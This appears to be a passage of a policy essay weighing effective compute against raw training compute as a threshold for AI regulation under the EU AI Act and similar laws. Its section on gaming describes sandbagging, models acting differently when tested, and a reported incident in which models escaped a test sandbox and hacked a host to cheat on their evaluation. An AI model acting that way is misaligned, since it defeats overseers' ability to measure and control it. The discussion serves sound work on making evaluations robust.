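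Anthropic responded at the time by opening its procedures to inspection. Under the second policy, it would commission an outside review about once a year, let staff report violations anonymously, and publish information about lapses. It deserves some credit for disclosing, in October 2024, lapses that its own review had found. But the policy stated that the outside review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that someone had calculated the ratio without having to decide whether it was right.

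The 2026 policy goes further by asking outside reviewers to comment publicly on the reasoning and redactions in Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says it is working towards making such reviews normal practice. It commits to one when a report both covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

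OpenAI makes a similar but more conditional commitment. According to the passages METR quotes, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and evaluators are "available and feasible" to use. It also publishes the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, though it may redact them.

The public can learn more about a model's dangers from these reviews than from a multiple of effective compute alone. But the reviews are less useful for catching a company that failed to test when it should have. An auditor with access to the company's data could have shown that a model recorded at 3x was actually at 5x, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable". The calendar rules were the easiest to check, since anyone who knew the dates of two assessments could tell whether the second was three days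 late.

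## Whether effective compute tracks risk better than training compute

A law has to identify dangerous models from every developer, including those with no safety policy. Effective compute predicts a model's capabilities better than a count of training operations does. Whether it also predicts danger better depends on the test used to measure it and on how well society copes with those capabilities.

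### The case for measuring results

Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarizes her argument that more compute does not necessarily bring more capability, and that more capability does not necessarily bring more risk. Effective compute could address the first objection, but the second applies to it as well.

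Hooker's evidence on capability comes largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by benchmark scores. In two years, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored lower than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion, and BLOOM scored lower than Aya 23 8B, which has 4.5 per cent as many parameters as BLOOM.

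These examples compare models by size, but the laws count operations. Llama-3 8B would have taken as much compute as Falcon 180B if Meta had trained it on 22.5 times as much text as Falcon. Some of Hooker's small models may have taken far more operations to train than their size suggests. The studies of algorithmic progress compare compute, so they support her conclusion better than her own examples do.

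If she is right, a threshold based on raw compute wrongly excludes efficient models and wrongly includes wasteful ones. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a badly designed run, and the reference method could have reached the same performance with 5 × 10^24. The model is above the current European threshold, but it would be below a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP.

Distillation makes a raw count of training compute even less accurate, because much of the compute behind the model went into another model. Epoch AI, in its essay with writers from Google DeepMind, divides this compute into three parts: training the small "student" model, training the large "teacher" model, and generating the teacher's outputs for the student to imitate. Policies typically count only the student's training. Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth.

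Counting only the student's compute puts DistilBERT at about 3 per cent of the compute of its teacher, BERT, although it is nearly as capable. Adding the teacher's compute overcorrects, putting DistilBERT at 103 per cent or more, above the better model. A measure based on results would put it below BERT but probably well above 3 per cent. The EU can still designate a student below 10^25 FLOP, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators.

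Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, creates similar problems. Microsoft used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to generate data for phi-4, which took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, an unusually large share. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, while President Biden's order left it out. But counting it still omits the compute that made GPT-4o good enough to write useful data. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and existing rules for counting operations are hard to apply to these. Epoch AI gives another example, reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training one may require generating millions of answers, and current rules leave out that compute too.

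Effective compute removes the need to tally training compute, since the tester needs only the finished model and the reference curve. It also avoids several disputes that Hooker lists: whether the count for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert, how to count compute when a developer merges separately trained models, and who adds up the total when one company publishes a model and three others train it further.

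The same amount of training compute also corresponds to different levels of capability in different fields. Hooker notes that models for code and biology typically need less compute than general ones, and that a model needs more for each extra language it covers. Under Biden's order, a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the training material. This would gain the developer nothing if the threshold depended on how well the model did at biology. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that raw thresholds give developers one more reason to economise on compute. That incentive is probably weak compared with the money they already save by using less, but a threshold based on model performance would remove it.

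The remaining advantage of an effective-compute threshold is that it would keep corresponding to the performance the legislature chose as algorithms improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. In a first-pass ranking of metrics, Heim and Koessler expect effective compute to need updates with "low to medium" frequency, compared with "medium" for training compute.

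A legislature could instead keep lowering the raw compute threshold. Epoch AI thinks that would be enough if better pre-training were the only change. But developers now also use several other kinds of training. Nobody knows well how much capability each kind adds per operation or how they interact, so no single correction would suit every model.

According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, and Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing in such models. Training compute may therefore be good enough to identify the first model with a dangerous ability. Effective compute is more useful for identifying later models that reproduce the ability with fewer operations.

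### When the performance measure is loss

Heim and Koessler object that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. They write that it tracks risk as well as training compute does if the measure is loss, and as well as the benchmark does if the measure is a benchmark.

Their argument about loss understates the case for effective compute. In the earlier invented example, a company trained a model with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model's loss gave it an effective compute of 10^25. A rival that used the same number of operations with the reference method would have the same training compute but a quarter of the effective compute. The company's model predicts text better, and only effective compute reflects the difference.

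Heim and Koessler can hardly dismiss that difference as irrelevant to risk, because loss is one step closer to risk than training compute is in their own chain of correlations. Their ranking of metrics fits this better than their text does, since they rate the correlation with risk as "medium" for training compute and "medium to high" for both loss and effective compute.

Training compute and effective compute put models in much the same order when the models are from the same year and their developers use similar methods, because more compute then usually means lower loss. The orderings differ more over time as methods improve, which matters because a law has to last for years.

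However, loss doesn't reflect every improvement. It should reflect much of the gain from distillation, because a student model that imitates a good teacher learns to predict text better than it would have alone. But it could easily miss a gain from synthetic data, because a model trained on textbook-style exercises may become much better at solving problems and no better at predicting ordinary web pages. Loss also misses most of what reasoning training adds. The loss version therefore corrects for better pre-training, which a legislature could also do by lowering its raw compute threshold from time to time. It does much less about the newer methods for which lowering the threshold isn't enough.

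### When the performance measure is a benchmark

Heim and Koessler are right about how models rank when effective compute is measured with benchmarks. With one test and one reference curve, each score corresponds to one amount of effective compute, and a higher score always corresponds to a larger amount. If the reference model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 60 per cent, a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP covers exactly the same models as a threshold score of 60 per cent.

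Any fault in the test carries over into the FLOP figure. If the test has no questions about a dangerous field, the figure does not measure ability in that field. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that a specialised model of how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone develop a biological weapon without needing much compute. Such a model would be far below any general compute threshold and could not attempt a general test written in English. Effective compute would catch it only if the regulator had a separate test and reference curve for that field.

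One practical use of converting scores into FLOP is that it makes an outdated test easier to replace. A legislature that wrote "60 per cent" into a statute would have to debate the right score again for the new test. If it had written "10^25 effective FLOP", a technical body could give the reference model the new test and use its score as the new threshold. However, a model's effective compute can differ more than tenfold between tests, so the change would move some models across the threshold. Old tests can also be linked to new ones without FLOP, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

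Effective FLOP are more useful than test scores for looking ahead. Test scores flatten out near 100 per cent, whereas effective compute can in principle keep growing by a roughly steady factor each year. Based on the estimates in Anthropic's 2025 policy, that factor was about 12. At that pace, a developer whose best model was at 10^24 effective FLOP could expect to reach 10^25 about eleven months later and could tell the regulator in advance.

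Hooker is sceptical about capability forecasts. She argues that results on particular tasks are often irregular and that researchers frequently fit their scaling curves to fewer than a hundred models, although performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. A developer may therefore forecast correctly when it will reach 10^25 effective FLOP and still be surprised by what the model can do at that level. Using effective compute as a common unit makes a test-based threshold easier to maintain and plan for, but it adds no information about danger beyond what the test scores provide.

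### Constant capability and changing risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully capture risk. Hooker compares two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A raw count does not distinguish them, although the safety-trained model is less likely to help a criminal. Effective compute does not solve this. If testers bring out everything a model can do, both models get about the same figure. If testers let the safety-trained model refuse dangerous requests, its figure falls, but anyone who gets around the refusals can still use the model's dangerous abilities.

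Some risks may depend more on a model's size than on its capability. Hooker notes that larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which makes them more likely to leak private information. A small, efficient model could match a large one in performance while memorising less, so effective compute might be a worse guide to that risk than training compute.

A fixed level of capability can also become more or less dangerous over time. When the first model that is good at finding software weaknesses appears, many programs have weaknesses that nobody has repaired. A few years later, defenders may have used equal or better models to find and fix most of them, so an attacker with the original model would achieve less. Pilz and colleagues think the companies with the most compute could help defenders, because their newer models will usually be more capable than any that attackers can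 train.

They are less hopeful about biology. Even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Governments might have to rely on other barriers, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The defenders' lead can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which further gains have little practical use, because smaller developers and attackers then catch up. A regulator might therefore have good reason to raise a threshold based on hacking ability after a few years but leave one based on biology unchanged.

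Heim and Koessler write that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a raw compute threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of a given risk, because better defences might justify a slower fall or even a rise. This holds only if society does not become more vulnerable, and they allow that attackers could become more numerous or institutions weaker. Cheaper computation could have a similar effect. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that heavy use of compute after deployment might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. In these cases, keeping risk constant would mean covering progressively less capable models, so even a constant effective-compute threshold would be too high.

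The risk a new model adds also depends on which capabilities people can already get. Pilz and colleagues stress that when a developer publishes a model's parameters, its capabilities spread at once and nobody can recall them. If anyone can download a model with a certain ability, the next model with that ability adds little danger, although its effective compute is just as high.

The EU AI Act may not be meant to target a constant level of capability. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, since lawmakers would otherwise have given a date for the comparison. On their reading, a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP would gradually come to cover models too far behind the most advanced ones to meet the definition. The Commission would have to raise the threshold as the most advanced models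 improved, so effective compute would be a less durable metric under the Act.

### Ever smaller developers

Pilz and colleagues explain what rising efficiency does to the number of developers that can reach a given capability. In their model, a developer invests an amount of money, i. Hardware turns the money into operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

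Both functions improve over time. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets also reach higher performance.

They illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability, X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to, then the medium-sized one, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company's models can do far more than X. In reality, the leading developers' budgets have grown too, and they keep many of their best methods secret, so their lead can widen even while X spreads.

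A constant effective-compute threshold is set at X. The table applies this threshold to Heim and Koessler's estimated hardware cost of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. The table assumes that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, that methods become three times as efficient each year, and that every developer can use those methods.

| Years after the law | Cheapest run above 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Cheapest run above 10^25 FLOP of effective compute |
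|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7 million | $7 million |
| 1 | $5 million | $1.65 million |
| 3 | $2.5 million | $92,000 |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $5,000 |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because small errors in the yearly rate compound. But even if methods improved only 1.8-fold a year, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, the cheapest covered run after five years would cost about $65,000. Heim and Koessler say that effective compute tracks cost, because most gains in performance come from more compute. That may be true of models trained in the same year, but over several years effective compute stops tracking cost, so a high threshold stops protecting universities and small firms.

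Thresholds based on raw training compute have a milder version of the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that about 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26, and warns that such numbers could strain regulators. An effective-compute threshold of 10^25 would cover all of the 165 whose methods were at least as good as the reference method, plus an unknown number of efficient models trained with less compute. It would also apply the same duties to a model just above the threshold as to one a thousand times above it.

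This is a fault only if society has adapted to X by the time small developers reach it, because regulating them would then waste their time and the regulator's. If X is still dangerous, the law should cover them, and a raw-compute threshold would miss them. On the table's assumptions, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches X a little over three years after the leader. This gives the regulator time to study the leader's model, watch what people do with it and decide whether to raise the threshold before most small developers reach X. An effective-compute threshold would need fewer revisions than a raw threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress, but it would need reviews of risk at least as often.

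Hooker would avoid growth in the number of models covered by giving extra scrutiny to only the top 5 to 10 per cent each year, ranked by an index of several measures. That would keep the regulator's workload more manageable, but a small developer's model could drop out of the group while still being dangerous.

### The risk of false assurance

Heim and Koessler also worry that, because effective compute combines compute with capability, officials might mistake it for a complete measure of risk and see less need for a proper risk assessment. They give no example of this happening, but it is plausible, since a figure backed by performance tests and called "effective" is easier to trust too much than an obviously crude count of operations.

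Regulators could lose the gain from a better metric by trusting it too much. Suppose ten models are dangerous. A training-compute threshold catches six, and a regulator who knows how crude it is looks for others and finds two more. An effective-compute threshold catches eight, but the regulator relies on it and doesn't look for others, so two dangerous models go undetected, the same number as with the training-compute threshold.

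Heim and Koessler hope effective compute can be a metric like GDP per capita, which can rise while most of a country's people get no richer. A combined score can likewise hide one dangerous skill. The regulator should therefore see the results for each field as well as the combined figure. The law should not treat a figure below the threshold as proof of safety, and it should let the regulator designate a model whatever its effective compute.

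## Whether a regulator could measure and verify effective compute

A law can use effective compute only if officials can establish a model's effective compute and defend the figure when the company disputes it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought regulators were not ready to do this. Some of their reasons have weakened since, mainly because the European Commission can now demand access to models. But effective compute still can't be reliably determined before training, when a regulator would most like to know it.

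### From the training plan to a dispute

Suppose a law covers models above 10^25 effective FLOP and uses the invented reference curve from earlier. A company books 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days to train a new model, and the regulator wants to know whether the law will cover the model.

Raw compute is easy to estimate at this stage. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, gives two methods. One starts from the hardware:

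C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the rated speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve. In its own example for the H100, the Commission uses a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a share of one half. With those values, the company's run comes to

2,000 × 3.02 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. If the company plans a model with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the result is also 3 × 10^24. The regulator can compare the two results and ask the cloud company to confirm the chip-hours.

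Effective compute also depends on how much compute the company's new methods save. Suppose that in small trial runs they matched the reference method with between a third and a quarter of the compute. If that carries over to the full run, the model will have between 9 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 effective FLOP, so nobody can say yet whether the law will cover it. To check even this range, the regulator would need the trial results and details of the methods.

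During training, the count of raw operations rises steadily, so anyone with the usage records can predict when it will cross a threshold. Tracking effective compute also requires testing checkpoints. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further, so a checkpoint from halfway through can make the run look less efficient than it will be. If the law uses benchmarks, later reasoning training may also lift the model over the threshold in the last few weeks of training.

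The regulator's task becomes much easier once the model is finished. It can give the same test to the new model and a reference model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and see which does better. It needs access to the new model, preferably including a version without safety training, and test questions the model has not seen. It does not need to know what data or methods the company used to train the model, or even how much compute.

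A regulator and a company disputing a model's raw compute would argue about records and which operations to count. If the rule used effective compute, the company could also argue that the test was unfair, that a badly tuned reference model made the company's model look better than it is, or that the tester misread the loss. A slight misreading can change the result by a fifth or more.

| Stage | Evidence for raw compute | Evidence for effective compute |
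|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chips booked, planned run time, model size and amount of data | Results of small trial runs, details of the new methods, a reference curve |
| During training | Chip-hours used so far, cloud records | Checkpoints, test data, the planned learning rate and later training |
| Before release | Final totals, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | The finished model, unseen test questions, scores of reference models |
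| In a dispute | Usage logs and the rules for counting | Everything above for the finished model, plus test settings, repeat runs and evidence that the reference models were well trained |

The first two rows simplify how raw compute is counted. Under the Commission's rules, a company that generates 100 pieces of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the operations used to generate all 100. It can leave out operations spent on failed experiments, safety tests and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. The estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, and the company must document its assumptions.

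One of the Commission's own examples shows why an auditor might want to use both methods. The Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with a billion parameters and about 370,000 hours of H100 time. The formula based on parameters and tokens would give the same total only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. The chips probably also did other work or ran well below half their rated speed. An auditor could ask for the logs to settle this.

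The same 30 per cent margin would be hard to meet for effective compute. On the invented curve, a tester would have to measure the loss to within about 0.01, which is feasible if everyone uses the same text and software. On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the score would have to be accurate to within about 0.04, a third of the gap between o3 and GPT-5. Even an error-free score would not be enough if the regulator had to convert it to effective compute using a slope as uncertain as theirs.

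### Heim and Koessler's verdict

Heim and Koessler rate eleven metrics in their first-pass ranking. Their ratings for the two kinds of compute are:

| Feature | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium |
| Measurable early | Before training and before deployment | Before deployment only |
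| Externally verifiable | High | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings in the table are milder than the accompanying text. They are "medium" for measurement, circumvention and verification, but the text calls effective compute "difficult to measure", "easy to circumvent" and "difficult to verify externally". A legislator who read only the table might think effective compute a reasonable alternative that trades some convenience for some accuracy. But the text concludes, "we currently recommend not using effective compute for regulatory purposes."

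In their conclusion, however, they call effective compute "a highly promising metric" and ask for more research on it. This is consistent with the problems they list, most of which research, staff or new legal powers could reduce. But they also think an initial filter should use a metric that regulators can measure easily and early. Better tests would make effective compute easier to measure, but regulators still couldn't measure it any earlier.

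### Agreeing on a standard

Heim and Koessler object that researchers have not agreed which performance measure to use, when in a model's life to apply it, or which prompts to allow. A legislature can choose a convention without waiting for researchers to agree. Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard method for measuring raw compute in 2024 either, and the Commission wrote one the following year.

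They also argued that the exact method of counting raw compute was not critical, because the largest training runs were using about four times as much compute each year. At that pace, an error of 30 per cent shifts the date when a company crosses a threshold by little more than two months. The same reasoning applies to effective compute, which grows faster. At the roughly twelvefold yearly growth that Anthropic's figures implied, a company whose effective compute was miscalculated by a factor of two would cross the threshold about three months early or late.

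That is a fair reply for small errors. It works less well for the choice of test, which can change the result more than tenfold and so move the date by about eleven months. It also does little to help a company with one model near the threshold, which needs to know its duties before it releases that model. Legal certainty therefore requires a long definition that fixes the reference models, the tests, the permitted tools and the number of tokens per question in advance. California drafted and then abandoned a clause covering models by equivalent performance, and a new attempt would need to spell out these details.

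In 2024, Heim and Koessler could cite only a few papers on algorithmic progress. There are now many more estimates, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a working example of the basket of benchmarks they suggested. But companies have largely stopped using effective compute in their own safety policies, so a regulator can't simply adopt an established industry practice.

### Before training

The EU's two-week notification period can start while a company is still planning a training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The guidelines justify this on the grounds that a large training run requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company knows how many chips it has booked before it knows how well its next model will perform.

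Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of performance highly unreliable. This is too pessimistic about loss, which companies already forecast with scaling laws. They are right to doubt forecasts of benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities, especially if the company plans a new kind of post-training. A company could still give the regulator a range, such as the 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 in the invented case. The regulator would have to decide how to treat a range that includes the threshold.

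Treating the top of the range as the forecast would be cautious, but it would encourage companies to submit low estimates. The regulator could compare each forecast with the finished model and penalise a company whose models repeatedly came out above its range, but this wouldn't correct the forecast for the model currently under review. If the law requires strong protection against theft, the company has to install it before the model is worth stealing, so a test after training comes too late. Raw compute is the better trigger for these early precautions.

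### Gaming and sandbagging

Companies normally want high test scores, because they advertise them, but a law based on effective compute would give a company trying to avoid regulation a reason to want low ones. According to Heim and Koessler, a company could get a low score by choosing tests on which its model does badly, training the model to do badly on particular tests while keeping the underlying ability, or making it underperform when the regulator is watching. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it without instruction.

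If the regulator chooses the tests, the choice of tests is no longer a problem. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model to fail, because the developer doesn't know which questions to target. The developer could still train the model to do badly on a whole subject, such as biology, but customers who wanted help with that subject would notice.

A company that made its model worse at a well-known coding test would lose sales, so a regulator should include some public tests along with the secret ones. A model that did much better on the public tests would deserve a closer look. The gap would not prove sandbagging, however, because the company might have trained on the public questions, making the public score misleadingly high.

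A regulator with access to the model's parameters could check for a hidden ability by fine-tuning the model briefly on similar questions. If its score jumped after far less training than a model would need to learn the subject, it probably had the ability already. Heim and Koessler recommend fine-tuning the model in any thorough evaluation, to bring out as much of its capability as possible. The check would not catch every case, because a developer or a model might hide an ability in a way that brief training does not undo.

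Loss is harder to fake. In the first-pass ranking, Heim and Koessler rate it "high" for difficulty of circumvention, the same as training compute. A language model writes by predicting text, so a developer that made its predictions worse to raise the loss would also make the product worse. The developer could instead submit a weaker model than the one it sells, but testers could compare the two models' answers. However, loss misses most of what post-training adds, including many of the abilities a regulator wants to know about.

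On sandbagging, Heim and Koessler cite two 2024 papers, one about deceptive tendencies in an AI assistant at a simulated company. Sandbagging by the model itself is the more troubling kind, because an honest developer may not know about it. A model that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave differently in each, and keeping the questions secret would not prevent this if the model could still recognize the test.

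An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can interfere with the evaluation itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. The models were trying to get a better result, so this is not evidence of sandbagging. Either behavior would make the score a poor guide to a model's ability, but cheating like this would cause a false alarm, whereas sandbagging could let a dangerous model escape the law. The regulator would have to keep the answers and the scoring software out of the model's reach, and read the records of what it did during the test.

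### Trade secrets

If a company published both its raw training compute and its effective compute, rivals could divide one by the other and learn how efficient its methods were. Heim and Koessler worry that this could intensify competition between AI companies. They also expect that verifying effective compute would take more proprietary information than verifying raw compute.

A regulator can test a finished model without learning how the company trained it, keep the exact result confidential, and publish only whether the law covers the model. Even that reveals a little about the company's training methods. If rivals estimate from the company's chip purchases that it used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator announces that the model exceeds 10^25 effective FLOP, they can infer that the company's methods are more than three times as efficient as the reference method.

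The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) already sets rules for protecting secrets during model evaluations. Independent experts who test a model for the Commission must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. These rules suggest a sensible arrangement for measuring effective compute. Testers could run their questions on the company's own computers, so that the model's parameters stay there, while the company keeps no record of the questions.

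A company would have to reveal much more to support a forecast made before training, because the evidence is its newest methods and the results of its trial runs. A regulator might do better to accept the forecast without that evidence and check it against the finished model later.

### Access and expertise

EU regulators no longer have the limited access to models that Heim and Koessler described in 2024. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

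Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the implementing regulation lets the European Commission ask for source code, the model's parameters, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can extend to everything the company's own employees have, and the company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

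This would be enough to test a finished model. With the parameters, testers could measure loss and try fine-tuning. If the company's staff use a version without safety training, employee-level access should include it too. But the regulation does not mention checkpoints, training records or scaling experiments, which the regulator would need to check a forecast or a company's own scaling curve. Inspecting one company's model cannot produce the public reference curve either, so the Commission would have to build that itself or pay someone to do it.

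Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on only two grounds. The first is to investigate systemic risks, but this covers only models that the law already classes as posing them, so the office can't use it to decide whether a model belongs in that class. The second is to check whether a company is meeting its obligations, if the documents the office has gathered are insufficient. If the Act included a threshold in effective compute, companies would have to notify the Commission of models above it, and the office could use the second ground to test a model that it suspected a company had failed to report.

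The office has begun with documents. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. In some requests, the office asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitored models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate its model.

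Expertise has also improved since 2024, though less than access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has over 140 staff. More than 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the Commission has also appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel whose remit includes model classification and evaluation methods.

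This is a small staff for the work. The roughly 165 models projected to pass 10^25 FLOP of raw training compute by the end of 2028 would mean about four per member of the safety unit, and a threshold in effective compute would cover more models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly under-resourced and cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office, so the existing staff could not spend all their time on one metric.

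The Commission can hire outside experts, but according to Lawfare, the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models is even more limited than the office's own staff. Many of the best candidates have probably worked for the companies they would test. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The office's strength in cybersecurity would help it test for hacking ability, but building a reference curve requires people who have trained large language models, and AI companies compete hard for them.

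American arrangements could add some outside checking. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, California has a registry of auditors, and AI companies made pledges in 2026 about embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. The value of these arrangements for measuring effective compute depends on the terms of access. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy may never need to run the model, and a registry lists available auditors but doesn't provide anything to inspect. Embedded evaluators are the most promising option because they could see checkpoints and trial runs as the company produced them. They would still need the right to use those results to calculate effective compute and report it to the regulator, as well as a common reference curve for comparison.

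Heim and Koessler's advice therefore still holds for a law that would use effective compute as its only trigger. It has become less convincing for a second test that a regulator would apply to finished models it already knows about. By 2026, raw compute had also become a less simple metric than they described, because post-training was no longer a minor part of the total.

### A workable protocol

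A regulator could use effective compute for such a second test in six steps.

1. *Registration.* A company tells the regulator about any training run above a fairly low amount of raw compute, such as 10^24 FLOP. It gives the planned chip-hours and a forecast range for effective compute. If the range includes the threshold, the company protects the model against theft as if the law covered it.
2. *A public reference curve.* The regulator pays for a family of models trained with one dated method, the largest of them at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It publishes the method, the scaling curve and the evidence that it tuned the models properly. It keeps the parameters of the largest model private, because that model has by design the level of ability that worried the legislature.
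3. *Secret tests.* Independent experts write questions in each field that the law is concerned with, and collect recent text for measuring loss. They publish a few samples so that companies know what to expect. When they replace the questions, they give the reference models the new ones too, so the regulator has to keep those models in working order for years.
4. *Measurement before release.* Testers run the finished model on the company's computers with logging switched off. They use fixed limits on tools and thinking time, and give the reference models the same allowances. They also test a version without safety training and try a short round of fine-tuning.
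5. *An error margin.* A model below half the threshold is outside the law, and one above twice the threshold is inside it. In between, the company has only the lighter duties, such as reporting and further evaluation, until a second test settles the matter.
6. *A right of appeal.* A company can ask for a new test by different experts with fresh questions. The duties continue while it waits.

On the invented curve, a factor of two corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.03, while a misreading of about 0.01 would use up the Commission's 30 per cent margin for raw compute. A wider margin would give fewer wrong answers but leave more companies uncertain. For tests based on benchmarks, the regulator would need repeated trials to find out whether a factor of two is enough.

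A company that appeals can't properly challenge questions it has never seen. The Commission's regulation has a procedure for a similar problem. When the Commission is considering a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. It can name outside lawyers and technical experts to inspect confidential documents, but they can't be its employees and can't pass on what they read. In an appeal over effective compute, similar experts could see the secret questions, which the regulator would then retire.

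### Where the protocol would still fail

The most obvious gap is at registration. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would never be tested, although better methods might take it past 10^25 effective FLOP. At the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency would improve tenfold within a little over two years of the reference method's date, and sooner at the faster rates. The regulator would have to keep lowering the registration threshold, which brings back the drift that effective compute was meant to prevent. Lowering it would add little burden, since registration requires little more than a form.

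The regulator might also miss a specialised biological model. It could afford separate tests and reference models for a few specialised fields, but not for all of them.

The result applies only to the model as tested, not to improvements that other people make after release. The company might also keep its most capable model for internal use. A law that required testing only before release would not cover that model, even though the company's staff could misuse it or a thief could steal it.

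The protocol also would not give companies the certainty they have with raw compute. In the hypothetical example, the forecast is within the error margin, so the company could spend several million dollars on training and not learn which duties it had until the weeks before release. It could avoid this uncertainty by assuming that the law covers the model, which would probably be cheaper than an appeal for a large developer.

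## California's attempt to cover models by equivalent performance

A protocol like that would take many pages of regulations. In 2024, California's lawmakers tried to do much the same in one 62-word sentence of a bill that never became law.

### The wording

In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). He wanted to prevent catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Developers of a "covered model" would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a detailed safety protocol. These duties would have begun before training, unless the developer could already rule out dangerous capabilities.

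The bill's first version covered any model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. Industry best practice and standard-setting organisations would determine whether performance was similar. This version also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

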